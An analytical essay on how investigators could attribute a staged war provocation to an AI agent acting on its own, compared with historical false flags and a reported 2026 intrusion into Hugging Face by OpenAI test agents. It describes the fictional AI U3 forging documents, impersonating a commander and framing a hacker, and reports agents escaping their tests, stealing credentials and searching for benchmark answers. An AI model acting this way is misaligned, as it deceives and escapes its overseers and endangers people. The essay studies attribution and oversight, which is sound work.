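# Tracing a staged provocation for war to an AI that acted on its own

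## What investigators would have to show

A provocation is a forged, staged or manipulated event meant to make one party use force against another. When one is discovered, investigators try to reach an attribution, a reasoned finding, with a stated confidence, about who or what was responsible. Until recently the suspects were always people, usually working for a state. Now the suspect could also be an AI system acting on nobody's orders, because such systems can write a convincing military order, imitate a commander's voice and work for hours without supervision. No known war began with a provocation by an AI acting on its own.

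Suppose that the intelligence service of Country A intercepts an order from the general staff of Country B to attack at dawn. A's government believes it and bombs B's airfields that night. B's general staff never sent the order. Months later, investigators trace the forged message to an AI system on servers in a third country, C, whose government says that it knew nothing and that the AI acted alone. To test that claim, an inquiry has to answer four questions:

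1. Was the evidence false?
2. Which system made it?
3. Who ran that system?
4. Who decided on the deception?

The easiest of these to prove is probably that the message was false. B can help, since its officers know what they sent and whether their aircraft were getting ready to fly. Analysts can also study the file's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was changed. Proof that the message was false might be enough to stop the fighting, but it would not identify the forger.

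Identifying the system that made the message takes more evidence. There may have been no AI involved, since a person who knows B's signals procedures can write a false order by hand. If a model did write it, investigators would want that model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to connect the message to it. With the weights, they could run the model, examine it, and see whether it produces similar messages in similar conditions. But people can copy or steal weights, so the same model may be running in several countries at once.

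Investigators therefore have to establish who ran one particular copy of the system. The hard cases involve an agent, which is an AI model run in a loop with tools so it can take many actions without a person approving each one. The operator is the person or organisation that started the agent and gave it its instructions. Investigators can use payments, account records and server logs to identify an operator without learning what the operator wanted. After agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, finding out whose agents they were and why they had done it were separate tasks.

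Whether an AI brought about the war or a government did so using an AI depends on which of them decided to deceive. An agent acted on its "own initiative", as the term is used here, only if it chose the harmful act and no person asked for it, planted it or meant it to happen. The main evidence would be the transcript, which is the stored record of the agent's inputs, reasoning text, actions and results. Researchers call the reasoning text, which a model writes before it acts or answers, a chain of thought. In the example, C's government or a company under its authority would hold the transcript, so the party with the most to lose from the findings would control most of the evidence.

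### Four explanations of the decision

After tracing the provocation to C's servers and identifying the agent, investigators would still have to choose between four accounts of what happened.

- Own initiative: C gave the agent some ordinary task, such as monitoring B's army, and the agent forged the order for an end of its own, or because a forgery helped it to complete the task.
- An order from the state: someone in C's government told the agent to forge the message, or told it to start a war and left the method open.
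- A hijacking or a backdoor: an outsider took control of the agent by feeding it instructions, or had tampered with the model earlier. A backdoor is behaviour that someone secretly trains into a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- An error with no aim behind it: the agent mistranslated a routine signal, say, or wrote a specimen order for an exercise, which someone then filed as real.

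All four look the same to A. In each, an order that B did not send appears in B's format, and the evidence leads to the same machines in C. Asking who gained does little to tell them apart, because C may profit from a war between its neighbours whether or not it wanted one.

C's officials have a reason to say that the agent acted alone, whether or not it did. If a minister gives an engineer a spoken order, the transcript will show only what the engineer typed, which may look innocuous. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn expected similar evasions from states that break arms treaties. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) quotes his prediction that a violator would accuse its accuser of fabricating the evidence. A violator that used an AI agent could also accept the evidence and blame the agent. Responsibility may also be mixed. C's officers might ask for a campaign to make A distrust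 B, and the agent might go further and forge an attack order without being asked. Investigators would then have to report that the officers intended the deception but not the war.

A hijacker supplies text that the agent acts on with its usual tools, from its usual account. Investigators with a complete transcript can search it for the planted instructions. A backdoor is harder to spot in the transcript because its trigger may be a common phrase or a date. Investigators would see an agent begin to deceive for no visible reason, and they might expect an agent acting on its own initiative to look the same.

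Error deserves more attention than it tends to get. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two routes by which existing AI could enter a decision to go to war: automated defences that respond by themselves, and decision-support systems that give leaders predictions or recommendations. A falsehood could enter by either route without any intent to deceive. On their account, language models predict which symbol is likely to come next, not what is true, so a model that produces a false statement is working as designed. Erskine and Miller also warn that people who credit these systems with human capacities may treat them as able to bear responsibility, and so let political and military leaders "off the moral hook". This warning bears directly on C's defence.

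A model can mistranslate a sentence without any purpose, so investigators have good reason not to conclude too soon that an AI acted on its own initiative. But a forged order, a matching lie to the other side and deleted logs are much harder to explain as a run of unlucky predictions. Investigators would need to show that the agent's steps served the deception and that the deception did not come from a person. They could do this without settling whether the agent has a mind or can really deliberate. One forged document will rarely be enough, but with a longer record of what the agent did before and afterwards, an inquiry can begin to estimate roughly how likely each explanation is.

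### Catalytic war

Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two states that a third party sets off. The name comes from the chemical catalyst, which starts a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. According to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, strategists mainly worried that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other.

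Kahn (1960) ranked catalytic war last among five ways a war could start, behind accident, games of "chicken", calculation and escalation, roughly in order of how probable he thought they were. He noted that the instigator could be an ambitious third nation or a desperate one. By 1962 Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* had treated the idea in a journal article, and Kahn had tied it to the problem of attribution. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, Kahn (1962) imagined a nation that loses two cities to missiles from submarines and presumably cannot tell which of several countries fired them. He added that if one country was the obvious suspect, that might make it even safer for another to launch the attack. He thought suitcase bombs would let private groups carry out the same kind of attack. He also foresaw a large power faking a small one's nuclear missile launch to justify disarming it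 by force, which is closer to the forged intercept.

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling examined the government that reacts to a provocation. He argued that an accident, a false alarm or third-party mischief leads to full-scale war only if somebody decides to strike, and that people are pushed into striking by the belief that going first brings an enormous advantage. A government whose forces can survive a surprise attack can wait for better evidence. In the example, A bombs the airfields overnight because the forger wrote in the message that the attack would come at dawn. Schelling also suggested that after an accident or possible third-party mischief, the two sides might at least verify that neither was treating the event as anything more. That would be a much smaller task than finding the culprit, and they might manage it in time.

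Catalytic war never happened, and many people came to regard the idea as unworkable. Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that it has become more plausible, because a third party that can manipulate information does not need a nuclear weapon. A shorter version published by the Modern War Institute describes a "double-sided" attack, in which the attacker convinces each of two states that the other is responsible. In another scenario, a state hires hackers to fake a video of one rival's commanders planning a first strike and leak it into the other rival's AI-assisted intelligence systems. In his milder, real example from 2016, a news site falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan had them too. Israel's defence ministry then said the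 report was fictitious.

In all of Johnson's scenarios, people do the deceiving and use AI as their instrument. An agent acting on its own initiative does not fit the older scheme neatly, and where it belongs depends on who runs it. If neither A nor B does, the agent is in the position of the third party in a catalytic war. If A's own intelligence service runs it, the better comparison is with "unauthorized behavior", which Kahn classed as a form of accidental war. The example he found most ominous came from the novel *Red Alert*, in which an American bomber general, whose superiors don't know he is ill, sets out to end the Soviet problem by himself. When the culprit is an insider, the deceived government holds the transcript and can investigate without a rival's cooperation, though it may be less willing to publish what it finds.

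### A fictional case

One published story, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, follows a misaligned AI (one whose aims differ from those its makers intended) through the whole process of starting a war. The story is fiction, and Clymer says that it is not a prediction and that his guesses about such a scenario are probably far off.

In the story, a company called OpenEye trains a model, U3, that reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, so nobody can read its reasoning. U3 secretly gains control of the company's data centres, and copies of it end up running in Israel, China and Russia. It plans to get the strongest militaries to wear each other down, then take power from humanity by force.

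It begins with a memo. An assistant in Zhongnanhai, the Chinese leadership's compound, opens a message that U3 has planted. A senior party member, it reads, needs a memo for an invasion of Taiwan in three months' time, and wants it left in a certain office. The assistant prepares the memo and a CIA informant collects it. After several weeks of further planted clues the CIA is confident that an invasion is coming. Meanwhile U3 feeds Beijing the matching lie, that the United States is plotting a pre-emptive strike on China's AI supply chains. Chinese leaders find this credible because American forces in the Pacific and American munitions production have both been growing. Finally U3 telephones a US naval ship off Taiwan in the voice of a military commander and orders a strike on a Chinese base. The authentication codes match, and the officer approves it. China destroys the ship, and the war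 is on. (The story dates its start to both June and July of 2026.)

The memo shows that even falsity can be hard to establish. The invasion it described was invented, but a real Chinese official wrote the memo in a Chinese government building, so an examination of its provenance would have found nothing wrong. Checking the other lie against events would also have misled Beijing, because the American build-up was real.

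In case OpenEye discovers the takeover of its data centres, U3 has also left a false trail pointing to an outside hacker who appears to have smuggled rogue instructions into its memory. It is ready to admit that it followed those instructions and to offer its help. An investigator who relied on that evidence would wrongly conclude that the hacker had hijacked U3. A rival company's AI accuses U3 of being misaligned, but officials discount the warning because companies that lag behind OpenEye have an incentive to slow it down. The strike surprises the American president too, but he does not want to tell voters that it was a mistake, and he persuades Congress to authorise the war. National security officials remain suspicious, which makes a nuclear exchange less likely, but no inquiry uncovers the truth before U3 releases an engineered plague.

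The scenario is not evidence of how likely such a war is. Its author gave U3 some abilities for the sake of the plot, including control over nearly every record that might prove its guilt. The president's conduct is plausible without such devices, because a government that has struck first on false evidence has its own reasons not to look too closely at where the evidence came from.

### Why exposure matters

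For much of the story U3 is cautious, because it fears that if OpenEye's researchers discovered its aims, whistleblowers might alert the world and stop it from spreading. It acts only once it no longer expects anyone to catch it. Outside fiction, too, any agent that plans around consequences has less reason to stage a provocation if it expects investigators to identify it while people can still shut it down. Kahn's remark about the obvious suspect applies the same reasoning to people, since a culprit who can count on someone else taking the blame risks little. But an agent that expects to win before investigators report their findings has little reason to fear them, and the prospect of exposure will not prevent an honest error.

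The other reason is that the remedy depends on the explanation. If C's government ordered the forgery, A and B have a dispute with C, and the model may have been only a tool. If an outsider hijacked the agent, C is also a victim, and someone has to find the intruder and block their access. If the agent produced the order by mistake, investigators need to question the people who passed it up the chain without checking it. If the agent acted on its own initiative, every copy of the model is suspect, including any that A's ministries use. If A continues to believe that B sent the order, nobody will take any of these steps, the model will stay in service, and A's analysts will keep trusting the channel that delivered the forgery.

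## Staged attacks and forged documents before AI, and how they were exposed

Earlier provocations give some idea of how long exposure takes and who supplies the proof. Japanese officers at Mukden in 1931, the SS at Gleiwitz in 1939 and Soviet forces at Mainila in 1939 each carried out a false flag, an act disguised to put the blame on someone else. The Gulf of Tonkin affair of 1964 began with a mistake. The Niger uranium documents, which reached American officials in 2002, were forged, and no inquiry has publicly identified the forger.

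### Mukden, 1931

On the night of 18 September 1931, explosives went off beside the South Manchuria Railway just outside Mukden (now Shenyang, China). Japan owned the railway and stationed the Kwantung Army in the region to guard it. The army announced that Chinese soldiers had blown up the line. It attacked their barracks about an hour and a half later, and by morning it held the arsenal and the airfield. Within five months it had overrun the main cities of Manchuria, and in March 1932 Japan set up the puppet state of Manchukuo there.

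Colonel Seishiro Itagaki and Lieutenant Colonel Kanji Ishiwara, staff officers in Japan's Kwantung Army, planned the operation as a pretext for conquest, and Lieutenant Suemori Kawamoto set the charge. In the army's version, Kawamoto was a witness who had been on patrol with six men when he heard a blast, turned back, found part of a rail missing and came under fire from the fields. According to TIME's *CHINA*, the Japanese said the explosion tore up 31 inches of track, yet the southbound express crossed the spot at full speed without mishap.

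The fullest account of what Tokyo knew is *Japanese Aggression Against China*, a chapter of the 1948 judgment of the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (IMTFE), the Allied court that tried Japan's wartime leaders. The foreign minister, Kijuro Shidehara, heard that the army was planning an "incident" and complained to the war minister, Jiro Minami, who sent General Yoshitsugu Tatekawa to Mukden to stop it. According to the judges, Tatekawa himself led the plot in Japan. He arrived on the afternoon of the 18th, let the plotters take him to an inn, heard firing in the distance while geisha entertained him, and slept until morning. When a Japanese consul urged Itagaki that night to negotiate with the Chinese, Major Tadashi Hanaya drew his sword and threatened to kill anyone who interfered. The prime minister learned of the fighting from a telephone call between six and seven the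 next morning.

The cabinet resolved the same day to keep the fighting from spreading, but failed. Minami showed the prime minister maps with a line he said the army would not cross, but the army crossed it almost every day. On 21 September a brigade of 4,000 men entered Manchuria from Korea without the Emperor's permission, which the regulations required. Although ministers had not ordered the provocation, they accepted its results, and the next day the cabinet agreed to pay for the move.

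The plotters had reason to expect this. In 1928 a Kwantung Army colonel had arranged the murder of Zhang Zuolin, the Chinese marshal who ruled Manchuria, by having soldiers mine the railway where his train would pass. The prime minister obtained the Emperor's permission to court-martial the culprits, but the General Staff objected that a trial would force the army to make military secrets public. The state had discovered who committed the murder, but it kept the evidence secret and nobody faced a court martial. The government fell in 1929.

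After the Mukden explosion, China appealed to the League of Nations. According to *李顿调查团档案文献集*, a Chinese collection of documents from the inquiry that followed, Japan's representative proposed a commission of enquiry on 21 November, and the League's Council approved one on 10 December. Lord Lytton, a British peer, chaired it. His commission reached Mukden on 21 April 1932, seven months after the explosion. *Itinerary of the Commission* describes how Japanese officials caused part of the delay by refusing to admit Wellington Koo, China's assessor on the commission, without whom Lytton would not go. They objected to Koo because he had advised Zhang Xueliang, the murdered marshal's son, who commanded the Chinese troops at Mukden.

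By then the army that had staged the explosion controlled the site and the city around it. It gave the commissioners its own account of the night, in writing and in conversation, and none of the plotters confessed. *After the Enquiry* reports that Japanese pressure made interviews with residents of Manchuria unconvincing, though many people sent the commissioners written complaints about the new state.

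The League published the commission's report, *Situation in Manchuria* (Lytton, 1932), that October. The commissioners were certain that an explosion had occurred on or near the railway between 10 and 10.30 p.m. In a passage that *Mukden Incident* quotes, they added that the southbound train had still arrived on time and that any damage could not by itself justify military action. They found that the Japanese had swiftly carried out a carefully prepared plan, and that the Chinese had no plan to attack. Zhang reportedly telegraphed his forces on 6 September, telling them to be patient and avoid using force.

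The commissioners therefore rejected Japan's claim of self-defence. But the newspaper summary *MANCHURIAN DISPUTE* reported that they did not rule out that the officers on the spot had thought they were defending themselves. The commissioners also did not say who had set off the explosion.

In its reply, Japan argued that the League's commissioners had ruled out only a "concerted or authorised" Chinese attack, so Chinese soldiers might still have attacked on their own initiative. Japanese officers had in fact done something close to this. Japan also insisted that only the officers on the spot could judge whether they had acted in self-defence. The Japanese diplomatic archives still file papers on the League's investigators, including Arita (1932), *11. From June 27, 1932 to July 1, 1932*, under a heading that attributes the explosion to Chinese soldiers.

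On 24 February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted a statement based on Lytton's report. Japan voted against it, Siam abstained, and a month later Japan announced its withdrawal from the League. The commissioners had rejected the excuse for the invasion without finding the bomber, but Manchukuo was almost a year old when the Assembly voted. Japan held the territory until 1945.

Japan's defeat gave investigators access to the participants. In 1946 General Ryukichi Tanaka, a former Japanese officer, testified at the Tokyo trial. In an internal memo from the trial, *Kanji ISHIHARA (ISHIWARA)*, Maxon (1946) noted that Tanaka had implicated five planners. One was dead and three were on trial, including Itagaki. The fifth, Ishiwara, never stood trial.

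Two years later the IMTFE judges found that the Japanese had planned and executed the incident. By then several plotters had admitted their part, and other evidence supported their admissions. A company commander at Fushun, an hour and a half from Mukden, had asked local police and civilians beforehand what they would do if an event on 18 September required his men to leave. The defence argued that he had guessed the date. The army had secretly installed heavy guns in its Mukden compound on 10 September, and on the night of the 18th its forces went into action almost simultaneously along some 400 miles of railway.

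Itagaki still maintained that the Chinese had attacked, and the court could be accused of bias because the victors had set it up. Hanaya, the major who had drawn his sword, provided better confirmation in 1956. Under no pressure from prosecutors, he described in a Japanese magazine how he had plotted the explosion with Itagaki and Ishiwara 25 years earlier.

It remained unclear how far up the decision went. The judges counted officers of the General Staff in Tokyo among the planners. Kawada's study of the army officers' circle around the affair, *満州事変と「一夕会」*, describes section chiefs at army headquarters who worked with Ishiwara's group and moved to support the Kwantung Army. One of them was Hideki Tojo, later prime minister. Leaders of a rival Chinese government in Canton concluded that the Kwantung Army had plotted alone and that Tokyo had not wanted it, according to *Sino-Japanese Peace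 Negotiations over the Mukden Incident*. Historians have continued to disagree, with Sadako Ogata stressing the officers' independence and James Crowley stressing how closely their aims matched those of the civilian leaders.

A state is legally responsible for officers who exceed their orders, so the League could hold Japan responsible without settling whether the officers at Mukden had acted on their own. An inquiry into whether an AI agent had acted on its own initiative would have to answer that question. It might find, as at Mukden, that some officials had heard rumours, others had quietly helped, and the government had kept whatever it gained.

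### Gleiwitz and Mainila, 1939

On the night of 31 August 1939, a small group of Germans led by SS officer Alfred Naujocks seized the radio station at Gleiwitz, a German town near the Polish border. They posed as Polish saboteurs, broadcast a short anti-German message in Polish and left a body at the scene. Germany invaded Poland the next morning, and Hitler cited border incidents in his speech to the Reichstag.

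German officials invited American correspondents to the scene but let no neutral party investigate. People abroad were sceptical, and Britain and France declared war on Germany on 3 September. Hitler had told his generals on 22 August that he would provide a pretext and that its credibility did not matter, since nobody would ask the victor whether he had told the truth.

Naujocks gave his account in an affidavit of November 1945, which prosecutors presented at Nuremberg that December. He said that Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, had personally ordered him to simulate a Polish attack because Germany needed proof of Polish aggression to show the foreign press. He waited in Gleiwitz for about two weeks until a code word arrived. Heinrich Müller, the head of the Gestapo, supplied an unconscious prisoner, whom Naujocks had laid at the station entrance. Naujocks believed the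 man was a condemned criminal, but later researchers identified him as Franciszek Honiok, a Silesian farmer with Polish sympathies whom the Gestapo had arrested the day before.

The affidavit describes a much clearer chain of command than any evidence from Mukden. Naujocks identified the men who gave him his orders, the purpose they stated and the signal to begin. But much of what historians know about the raid comes from him, and a prisoner who might face charges has a reason to stress that he was obeying orders. Erwin von Lahousen, an officer of German military intelligence, partly corroborated his account, testifying that his service had been told to provide Polish uniforms and identity cards. A court would probably never have questioned either man if Germany had won the war.

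The Soviet Union used a similar pretext against Finland. On 26 November 1939, shells landed near the Soviet border village of Mainila. Moscow said Finnish artillery had fired them, killing four soldiers and wounding nine. Finland denied it and proposed an investigation. The Soviet government refused, renounced the two countries' non-aggression pact, broke off relations on 29 November and invaded the next day.

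In this case Finland, the accused country, had good evidence almost at once. Observers at three Finnish posts had detected seven shots and estimated that the shells burst about 800 metres inside Soviet territory. Border guards had heard the guns on the Soviet side. The Finnish commander, Marshal Mannerheim, had withdrawn his artillery beforehand to prevent such an incident, and the batteries' war diaries later confirmed that none had been within range of Mainila. But all this evidence came from Finland, an interested party, and the Soviet government kept outsiders away from where the shells had landed.

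Soviet records became available half a century later. The Russian historian Pavel Aptekar examined the daily reports of troops in the area and found no losses for the days in question, which is strong evidence that the announcement of dead and wounded was false. The Finnish historian Ohto Manninen found evidence of a planned incident in the papers of Andrei Zhdanov, the party leader in Leningrad. Historians now generally hold that the Soviet side fired the shells and attribute the operation to the NKVD, the Soviet security police, though the missing casualties do not show who gave the order.

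Official admissions were less specific. In memoirs published in 1970, Nikita Khrushchev, the former Soviet leader, wrote that the Soviet side had fired a salvo and the Finns had replied. He then mentioned the rival version, in which the Finns fired first, and remarked that people always argue this way when a war starts. In May 1994 President Boris Yeltsin called the whole campaign a war of aggression, but that did not establish who had shelled Mainila.

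### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. On the night of 4 August the *Maddox* and another destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported a second attack and fired at radar contacts. Within hours the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, cabled that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes appeared doubtful. He blamed overeager sonar operators and freak weather effects on the radar, and he suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam anyway. On 7 August Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia, and only two senators voted against it.

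There was no second attack. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, compared intercepted North Vietnamese messages with the reports the agency had sent to officials. By his account, the North Vietnamese navy did nothing that night except salvage boats damaged on 2 August.

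The first errors were probably honest. An American listening post interpreted an intercept as a sign of an imminent attack and warned the two destroyers. Their crews, expecting an attack on a dark night in bad weather, mistook false readings for boats and torpedoes and reported a battle that did not take place. The earlier warning seemed to confirm their reports.

Hanyok concluded that people at the NSA then selected evidence to fit the claim of an attack. They left nearly 90 per cent of the relevant intercepts out of the agency's main reports, including those that contradicted the claim. He also found that a message treated as a North Vietnamese account of the battle probably combined two separate intercepts, and he could not find the original Vietnamese text. He did not find that the White House had ordered any of this, and the more likely motive was to cover up the first mistake.

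People at the NSA tampered with the evidence to cover up an accident. An inquiry into an AI incident could easily misread a similar record. If investigators found that C's officials had altered summaries and withheld logs, they might wrongly conclude that the officials had ordered the forgery. Investigators have to date each false statement and ask what its author knew at the time. Hanyok could do this because the NSA had kept most of its intercepts as well as the reports based on them.

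His study appeared in a classified NSA journal in 2001. In October 2005 the *New York Times* reported that officials had resisted its release, partly because they feared comparisons with the intelligence used to justify the invasion of Iraq. The NSA declassified it about a month later, 41 years after the event and 30 years after the Vietnam War ended. Doubts had been public since the 1960s, and in 1995 the North Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap told Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, that nothing had happened on 4 August. Giap's denial carried less weight than the agency's own intercepts because he had been the enemy's commander.

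### The Niger uranium documents, 2002–2003

In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of papers that appeared to show Niger agreeing to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium a year. Other intelligence services had already passed reports of such a deal to Washington. A State Department analyst was suspicious early on and remarked that one of the papers had an odd stamp from Niger's embassy. President George W. Bush nevertheless told Congress in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003 that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

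The United States gave copies to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body inspecting Iraq's nuclear sites, on 4 February. IAEA inspectors compared the format, contents and signatures with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government. One letter, dated October 2000, had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another, supposedly from the president, cited Niger's 1965 constitution, although a much newer one was in force. Seymour Hersh reported in the *New Yorker* that the team needed only a few hours to see that the papers were fake. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that the allegation of a uranium deal was unfounded.

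The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March, 13 days later. Their forces were already in place, and the uranium deal was only one part of the case for war, which also included aluminium tubes, chemical weapons and biological weapons. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had left the deal out of his presentation to the Security Council in February. Britain said it had separate intelligence about Iraqi interest in African uranium. On 16 March Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The White House conceded only in July, after the government in Baghdad had fallen, that the claim should not have been in the president's speech.

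The IAEA easily detected the forgery once it had copies of the documents, but no inquiry has publicly established who wrote them or whether a government wanted them written. Journalists traced them to Rocco Martino, an Italian with past links to his country's military intelligence service, who said he had obtained them through a contact at Niger's embassy in Rome.

### The delays compared

| Case | Type of evidence | Delay | Effect |
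|---|---|---|---|
| Mukden, 1931 | League inquiry on the spot, then testimony and admissions by Japanese officers | About a year to reject self-defence; 15 to 25 years for participants' accounts | Japan left the League and kept Manchuria until 1945 |
| Gleiwitz, 1939 | Affidavit by the leader of the raid; testimony about the uniforms | Six years | Evidence at Nuremberg, after Germany's defeat |
| Mainila, 1939 | Finnish observations and gun positions, then Soviet unit reports and party papers | Days for the Finnish evidence; about 50 years for the Soviet records | The Finnish evidence did not stop the invasion; the archives corrected the history |
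| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | The commander's doubts, then an official historian's review of intercepts | Hours for the doubts; 41 years for the public study | The air strikes went ahead; the study came 30 years after the war |
| Niger documents, 2002–2003 | Comparison with genuine letters and public facts | Five months after the papers reached the embassy; one month after the IAEA received them | Exposure came before the invasion but did not prevent it |

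Five well-known cases are not a fair sample, because historians cannot count the provocations that nobody exposed, and governments may have quietly dropped others when doubts arose in time. In the Mainila, Gulf of Tonkin and Niger cases, somebody had good grounds for doubt before the fighting began or widened. At Mukden, a train that arrived on time was an early reason for suspicion. Investigators took much longer to establish who had made the decision, and they learned it mostly from participants, defeated states and opened archives.

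An AI that acted alone might leave no human participant to confess, as Naujocks did when he described Heydrich's order. If C's agent forged the intercept without being asked, C's engineers and ministers could only testify that they had not ordered it, and guilty officials would say the same. Human plots also require people to talk beforehand. The commander at Fushun revealed the date because he needed a train and was worried about the town's defence. A single agent, or several copies of one, could prepare a forgery without alerting anyone this way.

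On the other hand, an agent's transcript may be more detailed than anything the plotters at Mukden wrote down, and investigators can read it without waiting for someone to confess or for a country to lose a war. Hanyok's work is the best comparison. It depended on the NSA keeping its intercepts and then agreeing to publish. The Soviet files remained closed for about 50 years. A transcript held by C's government could stay closed as long, unless someone inside leaked it, and C could delete it much sooner.

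The Niger case is the main exception to the reliance on confessions and archives, because the IAEA exposed the papers without the forger's help. An AI forger might not make the same mistakes, since a language model with a search tool can check who was foreign minister in 2000, so investigators can't count on finding a wrong name. But the inspectors also had genuine letters from Niger's government to compare with the papers, and a forger can't easily alter records that other people hold. In the example of the forged attack order, B could let inspectors compare the message with B's own signals logs, though that would not identify the forger.

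## The Hugging Face intrusion: finding out whose agents they were

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face soon knew that an AI had attacked it, but not whose AI it was. A government that had traced a forged order to an unidentified agent would be in the same position, although the Hugging Face intrusion involved no forged order and no war was at stake.

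### From detection to identification

Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion around Saturday 11 July. Staff had stopped it by Monday. The intruder had entered several internal systems and taken credentials and some internal data.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, told users that the attack was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Both suggestions assumed a hostile user, when in fact a developer had been testing its own models with their safeguards reduced.

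The developer was OpenAI, which did not know this either. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which the programmer Willison (2026) compiled from an OpenAI conference talk, gives the date as 16 July.) On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own research network during a security test, but the staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.

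OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July, partly by luck. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them after its own intruder took them. It told OpenAI that its investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, published the same day, reported that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

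So Hugging Face had held a clue to OpenAI's identity, though it is not clear when anyone there noticed the server name or how they interpreted it. The name was ambiguous because the agents had broken into that server too, so OpenAI could have been another victim.

OpenAI had better evidence earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to a security test, and on-call staff advised against stopping it because they saw no need. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI said its incident-response leaders did not understand at the time how significant the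 agents' actions were. When Hugging Face described an AI intruder nine days later, OpenAI first asked about its own data.

Most of this became public only later. On 29 July, Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI still had not said when it realised its models were responsible. OpenAI explained this in the conference talk the following week.

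### Why the signs of an AI did not identify the operator

Hugging Face published the fullest account from the victim's side, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. In a summary that the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. They averaged almost three a minute over four and a half days.

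A human team running scripts could produce that many log entries, so the pattern of activity was stronger evidence than the number of entries. Shivam stresses in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that investigators saw thousands of small, successive decisions, where conventional malware would have followed fixed instructions. Most of the actions failed, and the intruder kept finding other routes. It also worked from many short-lived computing environments. A human team could do some of this, but would be very unlikely to do all of it over one weekend.

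These signs showed that software was choosing the steps, but not who had given the software its task. Three kinds of operator remained possible.

The agents stole credentials, and a criminal could have rented or downloaded a capable model to do that. The main evidence against this explanation was what the agents looked at. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told the *Wall Street Journal* that the intruder browsed cybersecurity datasets and not anything a human attacker could sell.

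An intelligence service might want such datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical timeline, told Forlini that the agent issued destructive commands to the cloud systems only as simulations. He took this as a sign that it was not trying to break things, but a spy hoping to stay unnoticed would also have reason to avoid causing damage.

The third possibility was a test that had got out of control. Hugging Face saw early on that the agents appeared to run on a framework built for security research, and the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking benchmarks. In hindsight those were the best clues, because the agents were taking a benchmark called ExploitGym. Both companies concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers. But Hugging Face published that conclusion only after OpenAI had named the test, and anyone can use a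 research framework.

The agents attacked from a computing environment they had taken over from a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, so the network trail led to an innocent party. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that environment and used them to reconstruct the 17,600 actions. Without those logs, it would have had to rely on its own platform's records.

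Hugging Face also had trouble getting the logs analysed. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies these models as Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs did not leave Hugging Face. It said the work took hours, when it would usually have taken days. A government investigating a forged order would also need a model that it could run privately. If it suspected China, it would probably want to repeat the analysis with a model from another country.

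### What outsiders recovered

The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' reasoning with OpenAI's cooperation, while other analysts worked only from what the agents had left in public.

During the attack, a team noticed two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents were storing tools and stolen files, and SC World published the team's findings. The team listed 544 objects and retrieved 510. Some support the explanation that the agents were cheating, including files from an earlier security test and a tool that searched Hugging Face's systems for the name of the benchmark suite. Other tools went much further, into stored backups and a database, and the agents had altered one software package for a reason the team could not determine. The team concluded that nothing in the material distinguished this toolkit from that of an attacker "with much broader aims".

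The analysts acknowledged that their material covers only eight and a half hours of a campaign of about 108 hours, and only the activity that passed through those two repositories. The material also included working credentials that anyone could have read at the time. Another intruder could have used them to enter Hugging Face, and investigators might then have blamed the agents for that intruder's actions.

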